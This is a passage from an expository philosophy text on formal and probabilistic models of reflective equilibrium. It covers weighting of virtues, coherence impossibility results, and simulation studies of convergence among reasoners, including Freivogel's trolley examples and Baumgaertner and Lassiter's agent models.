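They end up believing that a bystander may divert the trolley and that *No killing* is false, with no view on framing the innocent or pushing the man. This is a full equilibrium state. Adopting *No killing* and giving up *Switch* would also score 0.975, but the process doesn't reach that state from this starting point. Stating an obvious consequence of one's views at the start can therefore reverse the final verdict on *Switch* and remove two convictions that nothing counted against.

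*Summary* discusses several possible replacements for the original measure of systematicity. The best meets only five of six intuitive criteria, so the chapter does not yet recommend replacing the original.

### Who sets the weights

Beisbart and colleagues argue that any version of reflective equilibrium has to trade its aims against one another, and that most informal accounts don't mention this. They describe three ways to choose how much weight each aim gets. Defenders of the method could claim that particular weights are part of it, and look for those whose results best match what they expect of reflective equilibrium. They could let the weights depend on the topic. Or they could leave the choice to each reasoner, which would allow the model to describe many real changes of mind but would give people little guidance.

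The choice of weights also affects older disputes about the method, such as Richard Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles a person's prejudices. In the model, whether the complaint is right depends on how much weight faithfulness is given.

Freivogel asks whether it makes sense to add up such different virtues. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking while meeting four plausible conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and not let one ranking always prevail. Samir Okasha applied this result to scientific theories, treating virtues such as simplicity and accuracy as the voters. The theorem doesn't apply if the virtues have comparable numerical scores, because then a large gain on one can offset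 a small loss on another. Freivogel thinks counting sentences helps make the scores comparable, but sees no reason to expect a uniquely correct set of weights.

Freivogel chose the weights in the trolley example by searching for settings that often lead the process to full equilibrium states. That is reasonable for studying the method at its best, but the search partly explains the success rate at those weights. The 2021 weights lead to the same end state in the trolley example. Beisbart and colleagues also report that their results for the four cases hold across a region of nearby weights.

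A reasoner in the model also can't give some commitments more weight than others. Someone who is certain about *Switch* and only mildly inclined towards *Don't frame* has the same starting point as someone with the opposite attitudes. Beisbart and colleagues left weights out to limit the number of adjustable settings, but say weights would be easy to add. Without them, the model can't represent Goodman's idea that people should keep the inferences they are least willing to give up.

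### Does the process or the end state justify?

Because the model defines good states separately from the rules for reaching them, it raises a question that most earlier writers did not ask: are people justified by the steps they followed or by the state they reached? Proceduralists think that following the right steps is what justifies people, wherever those steps led. Consequentialists about justification think it is the end state, and that the steps are only a means of getting there.

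Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the second view. They defend their rules by arguing that the rules raise Z, and accept that other rules might do this better. Their project's web page describes the simulation results as an instrumental justification of the method. Freivogel likewise treats equilibration as an imperfect procedure that aims at an independent standard but does not always meet it. Freivogel also argues that if justification is a yes-or-no matter, it requires a full equilibrium state. On this view, a bad fixed point counts against the steps the reasoner took to reach it, and critics have to show that full equilibrium states themselves can be objectionable. The state in which the reasoner keeps only *Switch* looks like an example, though a defender could attribute the problem to the measure of systematicity.

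Dicher (2020), writing about logic in *Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe*, rejects this separation. Dicher argues that problems with the method also affect the state, because the state is supposed to justify beliefs by being the product of the method. If the method doesn't guarantee sound results, neither the method nor the state has much value. The consequentialist can answer that the definition of a global optimum doesn't mention the method, so a state can meet it however the reasoner got there. But then someone who guessed the optimum would be as justified as someone who worked it out.

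On the consequentialist view, a person's history matters only through their initial commitments. Z includes faithfulness to those commitments, so the same theory and final commitments can be optimal for one person but not for another who started with different ones. Beisbart and colleagues mention Catherine Elgin's attempt to find a position between the two views, and suggest that a modeler could explore such a position by adding requirements about the process to the definition of equilibrium.

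The two views also differ on how much it matters that nobody could carry out the steps. At each revision the reasoner must compare every possible theory or set of commitments. According to *Summary*, Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's trolley article has 25 sentences, which gives 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments to compare in a single step. Beisbart and colleagues suggest simpler rules, such as changing at most one commitment at a time. For a consequentialist, such rules are only a less reliable way to reach the same goal, but for a proceduralist they change what people are justified in believing.

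Consequentialists have a harder problem in knowing whether they have reached equilibrium. A reasoner can tell they have reached a fixed point because the next round of revision changes nothing. To know that it is a global optimum, they would generally have to rule out better combinations of theory and commitments, which is an even larger search. Beisbart and Brun relax the standard by allowing a state close to equilibrium to provide justification. But in Freivogel's example, the state that accepts *No killing* and keeps *Switch* scores 97% as high as the best state and gives the opposite answer to it about whether the bystander may divert the trolley.

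## Whether coherence makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true

The optimization model treats a firm conviction and a mild inclination alike. A model based on probability can represent the difference because it starts from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Dellsén, in *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, uses credences to define equilibrium. In equilibrium, a person may accept a theory they consider probably false, so it is unclear how equilibrium is related to truth.

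### Accepting the most probable comprehensive theory

Dellsén treats a person's judgments as credences and their theory as something they accept. Accepting a claim, in a sense Dellsén takes from L. J. Cohen, means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in some context. Acceptance, unlike credence, does not come in degrees.

A theory is comprehensive, relative to a set of questions, if it completely answers all of them. Each question has a list of possible answers, and a complete answer settles whether each one is true or false. A person is in reflective equilibrium when two conditions hold:

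- Their credences obey the laws of probability.
- They accept, or are prepared to accept, exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory that their credences make more probable than any other.

Suppose the only questions are whether the bystander should switch the trolley and whether the bystander must not push the man. A reasoner divides their credence among three theories:

| Theory | Switch | Don't push | Credence |
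|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | yes | no | 0.40 |
| Side effects (killing is sometimes permissible, but never as a means) | yes | yes | 0.35 |
| No killing | no | yes | 0.25 |

*Most lives* is the most probable theory, so the reasoner accepts that pushing the man is not wrong, even though their credence in *Don't push* is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Dellsén explains biting the bullet as accepting an improbable claim because it belongs to the best overall theory. Accepting the claim doesn't raise the reasoner's credence in it. If it did, the reasoner would violate the standard rule for updating on evidence, and someone could offer them a series of bets on which they were certain to lose.

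A simpler rule would accept every claim with a credence of at least, say, 0.6. The reasoner would then accept *Switch* (0.75) and *Don't push* (0.60) but not the two together (0.35). They would also accept that each of the three theories is false, while being certain that one of them is true. A higher threshold leads to the same problem when there are more theories. With a thousand equally probable theories, the reasoner would have a credence of 0.999 that any given one is false.

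Dellsén's rule avoids this because everything the reasoner accepts follows from a single theory. That theory is consistent, since its probability is above zero, and whatever follows from its consequences also follows from it. Unlike degrees of justification, the rule doesn't favor cautious claims, because all the competing theories answer the same questions. It also doesn't need a separate score for simplicity. Dellsén relies on arguments from the philosophy of science that simpler and more unified theories are more probable, given plausible assumptions about people's credences.

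However, the choice of questions can change the verdict. Suppose the reasoner also wants to know whether animals' lives count. *Most lives* splits into two versions with credences of 0.20 each, *Side effects* into versions with 0.30 and 0.05, and *No killing* into versions with 0.15 and 0.10. The most probable comprehensive theory is now a version of *Side effects*, so the reasoner accepts *Don't push*, although their credences in the trolley verdicts have not changed. Two people with identical credences can therefore accept opposite verdicts because they are interested in different questions.

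### The missing process

Dellsén gives no procedure for reaching equilibrium, and so no rule for repairing credences that break the laws of probability. But the choice of repair can determine which theory is favored.

For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in *Switch*, 0.7 in *Don't push* and 0.3 in both together. These numbers imply a probability of 1.1 that at least one of the verdicts is right, which is impossible. Changing any one of them by 0.1 solves the problem:

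| Repair | Most lives | Side effects | No killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the credence in both verdicts together to 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| Lower the credence in *Switch* to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.4** |
| Lower the credence in *Don't push* to 0.6 | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each repair makes a different theory the most probable, so intrapersonal convergence depends on the part of the method that the definition omits. Dellsén hopes that research on degrees of incoherence will help to supply that part.

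### The random killer

The definition also allows people to believe anything, provided their credences obey the laws of probability. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider someone who judges that killing at random is morally required. This person may be calm, well informed about the facts and without anything to gain, so the judgment can meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. If they then apply the method correctly, they can reach an equilibrium that includes it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a view.

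The formal models can't exclude this person. In Dellsén's model, a credence of 0.95 that random killing is required is as acceptable as the same credence that it is forbidden. In the 2021 model, swapping a sentence with its negation throughout leaves all the scores unchanged.

One reply draws on Catherine Elgin's argument that an equilibrium must rest on commitments with initial credibility, meaning that they are tenable independently of how well they fit together. The killer's central judgment isn't, so its place in a coherent system doesn't justify it. This handles the example, but defenders of the reply have to concede that something besides coherence separates good equilibria from bad ones, and then explain where moral judgments get their credibility. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that more strongly held moral beliefs are more credible. His complaint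 applies directly to a model that starts from credences.

Another reply is that the example is a stronger objection to narrow equilibrium than to wide equilibrium, where the killer's judgment has to survive every relevant argument and background theory. Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a killer who keeps the judgment anyway to a scientist who follows scientific procedure but is unshakably committed to creationism. Knight also argues that screening judgments before reflection would require epistemic and moral standards that might conflict with the theories people accept afterward.

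The comparison suggests only that wide reflection usually removes monstrous views. Scanlon accepts this limit and holds that a person can search conscientiously for equilibrium without being justified in accepting the result. Kelly and McGrath's conclusion therefore stands, but it is a weaker objection to the view that the method is a source of justification than to the view that it guarantees justification.

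Brun and colleagues report that Folke Tersman proposes a stricter test for the starting judgments, under which people should not count a judgment as considered if their peers reject it. This would probably exclude the killer's judgment, unless the killer refused to count anyone who disagreed as a peer. Tersman replies that people agree on enough moral principles to identify their peers even when they disagree about others. Tersman acknowledges that the test leaves fewer judgments to start from, which makes a reasoner less likely to have a unique equilibrium.

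### When agreement counts as evidence

The reply from initial credibility assumes that coherence can strengthen credibility but not create it. "Coherence" here means that claims support each other or agree, not that credences obey the laws of probability. Philosophers have tested the assumption with a model of witnesses.

Suppose John has a 10% chance of being guilty. Each witness names John with probability 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.2 if not. The witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether John is guilty, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. One report naming John raises the probability of guilt to 25%, two raise it to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. Witnesses who are individually weak can therefore make a strong case together, as C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946.

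Both conditions are necessary here. If the witnesses are as likely to name John when he is innocent as when he is guilty, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree. If later witnesses copy the first, it stays at 25%.

Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could establish the truth even if none of them had any credibility alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Huemer later rejected the argument and proposed different definitions of independence and lack of credibility. Under these definitions, coherence can create credibility but doesn't always do so.

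On the standard definitions, if none of the random killer's judgments has any credibility alone, adding more that fit the first does not make any of them more likely to be true, which supports Elgin's reply.

### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Even with independent and partly reliable sources, a more coherent set of claims may be less likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued for this in 1994. The claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly fit together better once we add that Tweety is a penguin, but all three are less likely to be true together than the first two. Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this argument leaves out the evidence for the added claim. If another source reports that Tweety is a penguin, the larger set may become more probable than the smaller set was before the report.

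Later proofs take the reports into account and cover any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who reports them. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for example, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both say "Steve did it", their claims score 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", their claims score 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3, because the agreement is less striking. Another measure, the overlap between the claims, gives both pairs the maximum score of 1.

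Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, considers two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each is either completely reliable, with probability r, or makes the claim with the same probability whether or not it is true. That probability equals h, the claim's own probability before anyone speaks. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

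For the two pairs of witnesses, this gives:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Steve | Steve, Martin or David |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the witnesses are probably unreliable, the vaguer claim is more likely to be true because it was more likely to begin with. When they have an even chance of being reliable, the specific claim is more likely to be true, since two unreliable witnesses would rarely agree on it by chance. A measure of coherence ignores reliability, so it has to rank the pairs the same way in both rows. If it ranks either pair higher, it is wrong in one row. Olsson proved that every measure whose value varies in this two-witness case fails this way at some level of reliability.

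The overlap measure escapes Olsson's proof because it doesn't vary here. One might also object that the comparison is unfair, since one claim was more probable from the start. An earlier result, from 2003, meets both points. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, ask whether more coherent information deserves more confidence when other things are equal, and their proof also holds the initial probability fixed. Here is an example with two sets of three claims:

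| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one false | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exactly two false | 0 | 0.7 |
| All three false | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true, after reports from weak sources | **0.31** | 0.27 |
| Probability that all are true, after reports from strong sources | 0.77 | **0.79** |

The weak sources are half as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, and the strong sources are a tenth as likely. With strong sources, three false reports are very improbable, so the main risk is a single error, which is more common in the first set. With weak sources, the second set is less likely to be true because two errors are so common in it. No ranking based on the claims alone can therefore be right for both kinds of source.

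These results rule out a measure that always works, but coherence may still be a useful guide. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, construct a partial ordering that ranks some pairs of sets and leaves others unranked. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one on almost all established measures. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, defends an earlier proof that coherence tracks truth if one holds more factors fixed, though fixing enough of them could make the result trivial.

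Others doubt that probability is the right framework. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) uses Thagard's ECHO to examine the question and argues that the impossibility results don't apply to explanatory coherence. Olsson had argued that a framework like Thagard's was unlikely to help. Millgram's objection that acceptance by ECHO doesn't guarantee truth also remains, even if ECHO accepts reports more readily when they agree.

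### Moral judgments as witnesses

Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks. On this view, judgments about cases resemble the witnesses' reports, so it matters whether the judgments are partly reliable and independent of one another.

Peter Singer's evolutionary argument challenges both the credibility of individual moral judgments and their independence from one another. Singer suggests that people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others because they evolved to react against close-up violence. If so, they would object whether or not pushing him was wrong. Widespread agreement would add no support, since everyone's reaction would have the same cause. A realist can include Singer's theory among the background theories weighed in a wide equilibrium, but still needs some reason to trust the judgments that remain.

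One person's beliefs may also not be independent of each other. Someone who already accepts a principle may let it influence how they judge new cases, and then the judgments fit the principle partly because it shaped them. This is one reason some philosophers start from the public's judgments about cases, which, as Knight notes, don't depend on the philosopher's principles. A similar worry applies to claims that language models become more accurate when they make their own answers coherent, since all the answers come from one model.

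Equilibration makes the problem worse because it is designed to produce agreement. In Freivogel's trolley example, the reasoner reaches a perfect fit by reversing their judgment about *Switch*. A detective wouldn't count a witness's story as extra evidence if the witness had changed it to match the others. For a realist, then, the evidence is mainly how well a theory fits the initial commitments, and the perfect final score for account adds little.

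Constructivists, by contrast, think that moral truth depends in some way on what people would accept after suitable reflection. Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. If a moral claim is true because it belongs to the right kind of equilibrium, coherence doesn't have to be evidence of a separate fact, so the impossibility results are no objection to it. Those results still matter to people who haven't finished reflecting, because their present judgments are only fallible evidence of what they would accept after reflection.

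But constructivists have to say whose equilibrium counts. If each person's own equilibrium makes claims true for that person, the random killer is right to kill. If only equilibria that start from reasonable judgments count, something other than equilibrium determines which judgments are reasonable. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) examines a long-standing charge of this form, that the method either leads to relativism or is disguised intuitionism, relying on moral intuitions that count as justified without further support.

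A realist can take two conflicting equilibria as a sign that at least one is mistaken, but a constructivist who identifies moral truth with a person's own equilibrium can't. On this constructivist view, if one reasoner could reach either equilibrium from the same starting point, the reasoner's choices along the way would determine what was right.

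## Simulations of how many equilibria one reasoner can reach

If one reasoner can reach conflicting equilibria from the same starting point, the problem is most serious for constructivists, but other critics also count such cases against the method. To measure how often they occur in the 2021 model, Freivogel generated 13,000 random dialectical structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences are labels without content.

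For each structure, the program drew two random sets of initial commitments with at least three sentences each, which gave 26,000 starting points in total. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, as in the trolley example. When options tied, the program followed all of them, so it found every end point reachable from each starting point. Freivogel then counted only full equilibrium states, the method's best results.

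### One starting point, one end point?

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium state | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Of these, starting points that led to exactly one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs that reached the same state, where each reasoner had exactly one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Intrapersonal convergence is common here but not guaranteed. The 77% excludes the nearly half of starting points that led to no full equilibrium state. Of all 26,000 starting points, 40% led to exactly one, and some of these 10,440 may also have had branches that ended in worse fixed points.

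Convergence between different reasoners is much rarer, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter also found with a different model. Even the 27% depends on how Freivogel's program chose the pairs. It spread them evenly by the number of sentences on which they differed, so the sample has more near-identical pairs than a purely random draw would. Freivogel concludes that uniqueness is too strict a standard and that defenders should accept pluralism, the view that several equilibria can be justified.

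Path dependence in this model comes only from random choices between tied options. At each step the reasoner compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, so the end point doesn't depend on which sentence they consider first.

Ties are frequent partly because the model gives every commitment the same importance. If commitments differed in strength, exact ties would be rare. But near ties would still be common, and a slight difference in confidence would then decide the outcome.

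Critics such as Bonevac and McPherson worry about a different kind of path dependence, in which the order of small adjustments matters. The original model excludes this by design. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, also tested a version in which the reasoner can change their view of only one sentence per step, which is closer to how people think. Across all the weights they tried, a starting point led to about 4.1 fixed points on average, compared with about 3.2 in the original model.

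### Do two reasoners move closer together?

Two reasoners can come to agree more without agreeing on everything. Freivogel measured this in two ways, using the 3,940 pairs in which both reasoners reached at least one full equilibrium state. Some reasoners had several end points, so there were 7,368 pairs of end points to compare.

The first measure is compatibility, meaning that the two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that began compatible, 83% stayed so, and 27% of the rest became compatible.

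Part of this rise comes from people resolving inconsistencies in their own commitments, not from coming to agree with each other. Initial commitments that are inconsistent on their own are incompatible with everyone else's, whereas full equilibrium states are always consistent. In Freivogel and Cacean's similar random structures, about 45% of starting points were inconsistent. At that rate, about 70% of random pairs would be incompatible because at least one person's commitments were inconsistent.

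The second measure, similarity, compares two sets of commitments sentence by sentence. A contradiction adds two points of difference, and a sentence on which only one person has a view adds one. The total is scaled so that 1 means identical and 0 means opposed on everything. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, and it rose most for pairs that began far apart. This measure is less sensitive to inconsistent starting points, so it is better evidence that the process brings people a little closer together.

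The process can also create disagreement. Suppose two people have compatible commitments, but every theory that covers both sets needs many principles. Each person then prefers a simpler theory of their own. If the two theories contradict each other, each person revises their commitments to fit their theory, and they end up disagreeing about matters they didn't disagree about before.

Freivogel credits systematicity with most of the gain in agreement. Few theories score well on it, so people who start in different places often choose the same one. Runs with other weights give some support to this:

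| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs sharing their only end point | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |

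The weights must add up to 1, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The second and third rows have the same systematicity weight, and the row with the lower faithfulness weight has more shared end points. Among the three rows with a faithfulness weight of 0.10, raising the systematicity weight from 0.20 to 0.35 makes no clear difference, but raising it to 0.55 does. Agreement therefore seems to depend on both a strong preference for simple theories and a weak attachment to one's initial views.

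Giving systematicity too much weight creates a new problem, because one starting point can then lead to many fixed points. In Freivogel and Cacean's runs of the original model, a starting point led to one or two fixed points on average at most settings, but to 17 when systematicity had a weight of 0.8. Every theory with a single principle gets the top score for systematicity, and little else counts at that setting. As a result, many theories are tied or nearly tied.

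### Does anything go?

Some critics make the stronger charge that the method could justify any view. Sem de Maagt, for example, suspects that there may be as many equilibria as starting points. Freivogel tested this on 30 further random structures, running the process from every possible starting point. With seven sentences, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points, not counting the empty set.

In the median structure, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium state, but there were only 22 different end points. De Maagt's version of the charge therefore fails in this model. The preference for simple theories explains much of the reduction. Seven sentences and their negations allow at most 14 one-principle theories. When Freivogel raised the weight of systematicity to 0.55, the median number of end points fell to 16.

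The charge can also be that, for any single sentence some equilibrium supports, another equilibrium supports its negation. This was true in all 30 structures, because every sentence appeared in some end point and so did its negation.

This had to happen. If someone's initial commitments are a sentence that is consistent with the arguments, along with everything it implies, they can adopt that sentence as their theory. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are then all 1, so Z is 1 and the process stops where it began. This is true for every such sentence and at any weights. Kelly and McGrath's random killer is in this position if the killer's view follows from one principle and the killer already accepts all its consequences.

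The end points reached from a single starting point together included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. Freivogel therefore proposes reporting an equilibrium relative to a person's "epistemic situation", meaning their initial commitments, the available arguments and the weights. On this proposal, opposite views can both be justified, but for people in different situations.

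Freivogel adds that people who discover such a disagreement should doubt whether they have all reached equilibrium, and should reconsider. This advice is reasonable, but these simulations do not test it because the reasoners never learn about each other's views.

### How rarely the process reaches full equilibrium

In the one structure that Beisbart and colleagues tested, well over half of the runs ended in full equilibrium. Freivogel and Cacean repeated the simulations with 200 random structures of six to nine sentences (12 to 18 counting negations), 20 starting points for each size and 36 settings of the weights.

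They also varied the model. The original scores use the function G(x) = 1 − x², but nobody had given a reason for the square, so they compared it with the linear version, G(x) = 1 − x. They ran each version with the original search and with one that changes a single sentence at a time. The four combinations gave 576,000 runs.

| Version | Fixed points that are global optima | Fixed points that are full equilibrium states |
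|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, all options compared (the original) | 76% | 9% |
| Quadratic, one sentence at a time | 33% | 5% |
| Linear, all options compared | 73% | 23% |
| Linear, one sentence at a time | 45% | 20% |

The original process usually finds a state with the highest possible score (a global optimum), but it rarely reaches full equilibrium. A better search would not help much, because only 12% of the global optima in the quadratic model are full equilibrium states. The rest still have some mismatch between theory and commitments.

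The averages combine very different results for different weights. Weights that make global optima more likely to be full equilibrium states also tend to make fixed points less likely to be global optima. When account has a weight of 0.8, every global optimum in the original model is a full equilibrium state, but only 31% of fixed points are global optima. The reasoner probably commits too early, accepting whatever their first theory implies, and after that any change worsens the fit. When systematicity has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, 97% of fixed points are global optima, but hardly any are full equilibrium states.

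The convergence study's result, with 52% of starting points leading to full equilibrium, looks much better because Freivogel chose weights that favor it. Anyone who thinks faithfulness deserves more weight than account should expect much lower rates.

As the pool grows from six sentences to nine, the share of full equilibrium states among the different end points falls in all four versions. The versions that change one sentence at a time, which are the only ones fast enough for larger pools, also become worse at finding global optima. One likely reason is that resolving a conflict involving an argument with several premises may require two changes at once.

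### The tipping line

In the linear versions, the results change abruptly when the weight of account overtakes the weight of faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean call this boundary the tipping line and prove why it exists. With the linear function, the score of a state is

Z = 1 − (wA · D_acc + wF · D_faith) / N − wS · (|T| − 1) / |T̄|

D_acc and D_faith are sums of separate penalties for each sentence. As long as the theory stays the same, the last term is constant, so the reasoner can consider each sentence on its own.

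Suppose first that account has more weight than faithfulness, and that the reasoner has a commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't cover. Changing or dropping the commitment to fit the theory removes an account penalty of 1 and adds a faithfulness penalty of at most 1, so Z rises by at least (wA − wF)/N. If the theory implies something on which the reasoner has no view, accepting it removes a penalty of 0.3 and adds none. Removing any misfit therefore raises Z, so at every global optimum the commitments fit the theory perfectly and the reasoner is in a full equilibrium state.

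If faithfulness has more weight than account, readopting an initial commitment that the reasoner has given up also raises Z, because it removes a faithfulness penalty of 1 and adds an account penalty of at most 1. At a global optimum, then, the reasoner keeps every initial commitment, even if some of them contradict each other.

Both results also hold for fixed points, except that when account has more weight, a fixed point may not be a global optimum even though its fit is perfect, because the reasoner may have settled on the wrong theory.

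In the trolley case, suppose the theory is *No killing* and the reasoner still believes *Switch*. Replacing *Switch* with its negation gains wA/4 through account and loses wF/4 through faithfulness. The reasoner therefore gives up *Switch* if account has more weight and keeps it if faithfulness does, however small the difference. Brandt's complaint that the method reshuffles prejudices is almost literally true when faithfulness has more weight, because the reasoner can then add beliefs but never abandon any.

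In the quadratic version, the same effect is gradual, with no sharp threshold, because the penalty for one misfit depends on how many others there are. In Freivogel's preparatory runs of the original model, an average of 74% of globally optimal fixed points were full equilibrium states when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% when it did not.

The linear versions reach full equilibrium more often than the original model, but many of these equilibria are trivial. With weights of 0.2 for account, 0.7 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, Freivogel and Cacean found that every fixed point of the linear version that compares all options was a full equilibrium state. In 60% of them, the reasoner had only one commitment left, and their theory was that same sentence. In the original model, fewer than 1% of fixed points are of this kind. A high rate of full equilibrium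 is therefore a good reason to prefer a model only if its end points are also informative.

### Does the method only preserve prejudices?

Peter Singer and others have objected that coherence is too easy to achieve. A person can tidy up a few contradictions and keep their prejudices. To test this, Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two procedures that are conservative on purpose:

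- **Streamlining** finds a minimal set of axioms for the initial commitments and then accepts exactly what those axioms imply.
- **Simplistic adaptation** keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one of them at random.

If the objection is right, the model should do no better than these. Freivogel compared how far the reasoner moved from their initial commitments, how often inconsistencies remained, and how few principles the final theory needed. The test covered every combination of 225 structures, 25 starting points and two weight settings, for a total of 11,250 runs.

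The model's performance against the baselines depended on the weights. One setting did worse on distance and inconsistency and about as well on simplicity, while the other did better on all three. Freivogel found that successful settings generally gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity, and concluded that the method is not too conservative if it gives substantial weight to theoretical virtues.

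The results on inconsistency are the most useful of the three, since removing a contradiction is an improvement on almost any view. In Freivogel and Cacean's larger study, these results also depended heavily on the weights. Averaged over all settings of the original model, 54% of the fixed points reached from inconsistent commitments were still inconsistent. But when account had at least half of the total weight, at least 78% of all fixed points were consistent. When the initial commitments were consistent, 96% of the fixed points were too.

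Distance is weaker evidence, because a reasoner who moves far from their initial views may have dropped a prejudice or a sound conviction, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. In the trolley case, the reasoner who ends up believing little more than *Switch* has moved further than one who keeps all three verdicts, but few people would call that progress.

The tests also do not resolve the most worrying case, a random killer who starts with a perfect score and so never changes their mind, whatever the weights. Changing this person's mind would require a new argument or different initial commitments, but the model holds both fixed.

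### From random structures to moral topics

Random structures are useful for refuting general claims. De Maagt's suspicion and the hope for a unique equilibrium both concern what the method does in general, so a counterexample counts against them even if its sentences mean nothing. The simulations also suggest explanations that one can then check by proof, as Freivogel and Cacean did with the tipping line.

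The simulations are much less useful for predicting how often real people would agree. In ethics, a principle typically implies many verdicts, while a single verdict implies few principles. In a random structure, any sentence may imply any other, and none are set aside as principles. The starting points are also random, whereas real people usually share many convictions, such as that slavery is wrong, which could make agreement more common than in the simulations. But people who share a tradition may also share its mistakes, in which case their agreement would be a poor sign that they had reached the right view.

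Real arguments also involve far more than nine sentences. Freivogel expects more sentences to produce more ties and so more end points, but nobody can check this directly with the original model because its search takes too long. Freivogel and Cacean say their results give no solid basis for conclusions about larger pools of sentences.

Sentences without content also cannot show whether a change is an improvement. The program can record that a reasoner gave up sentence 3 to keep sentence 5, but whether that was wise depends on what the sentences mean. Freivogel accepts this limit, noting that even if the process usually raises a reasoner's score, random examples cannot show that the gain is enough to justify the reasoner's beliefs.

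## Simulations of groups and debates

Freivogel's simulated reasoners reflect alone, with every sentence and argument available from the start. Most people meet hard cases one at a time and often know what others think about those cases. Several researchers have built models with one or both of these features to find out when a group would come to share a view.

### Judging one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter represent a case as a string of yes-or-no answers to questions about its features. They leave the questions open, but these four would suit the trolley cases:

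1. Does the act save more lives than it costs?
2. Is the victim's death only a side effect?
3. Does the agent act from a distance?
4. Has the victim agreed to die?

Diverting the trolley towards one person is then YYYN, and pushing the man off the footbridge is YNNN.

A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the center and still fall under the principle. For example, a principle centered on the switch case (YYYN) with a tolerance of 0.25 permits any killing that differs from that case in at most one feature, which covers five of the 16 possible cases. Pushing the man differs in two features, so the principle forbids it.

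Agents take the cases one by one and permit or forbid each. Some cases come with an intuition and others don't. If there is no intuition, or if it agrees with the principle, the agent follows the principle. Suppose the next case is NYYY, in which a bystander diverts a trolley away from one person and towards another who has volunteered to die. The agent's intuition is that this is permissible, but the case differs from the center in two features, so the principle forbids it. The agent has four ways to respond:

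| Response | Principle afterwards | Verdict on the volunteer case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the intuition | Unchanged | Forbidden |
| Postpone the case | Unchanged for now | None yet |
| Move the center | YYYY or NYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Permitted |
| Change the tolerance | YYYN, tolerance 0.5 | Permitted |

The last two responses also affect other cases. Raising the tolerance to 0.5 permits 11 of the 16 cases, including pushing the man off the footbridge. Moving the center can produce either of two new principles. Each still permits five cases, but the only cases they both permit are the switch case and the volunteer case.

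The order of the cases matters because agents never reconsider a verdict, so earlier verdicts can rule out some of these responses. An agent that has already forbidden pushing the man can't raise the tolerance to 0.5. An agent that has already permitted YYYY can't move the center to NYYN, because NYYN differs from YYYY in two features.

When agents return to a postponed case, they drop their intuition about it and judge it by the principle. This guarantees that every agent finishes after considering each case at most twice, with a principle that fits all their verdicts.

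### What ten agents had to share

The simulations used communities of ten agents and cases with five features. Five features give 32 possible cases and 128 principles, not counting those that permit everything or nothing. Two agents who each picked one of the 128 at random would match less than 1% of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted how many different equilibria each community reached, from one (all agents agree) to ten (no two agents agree).

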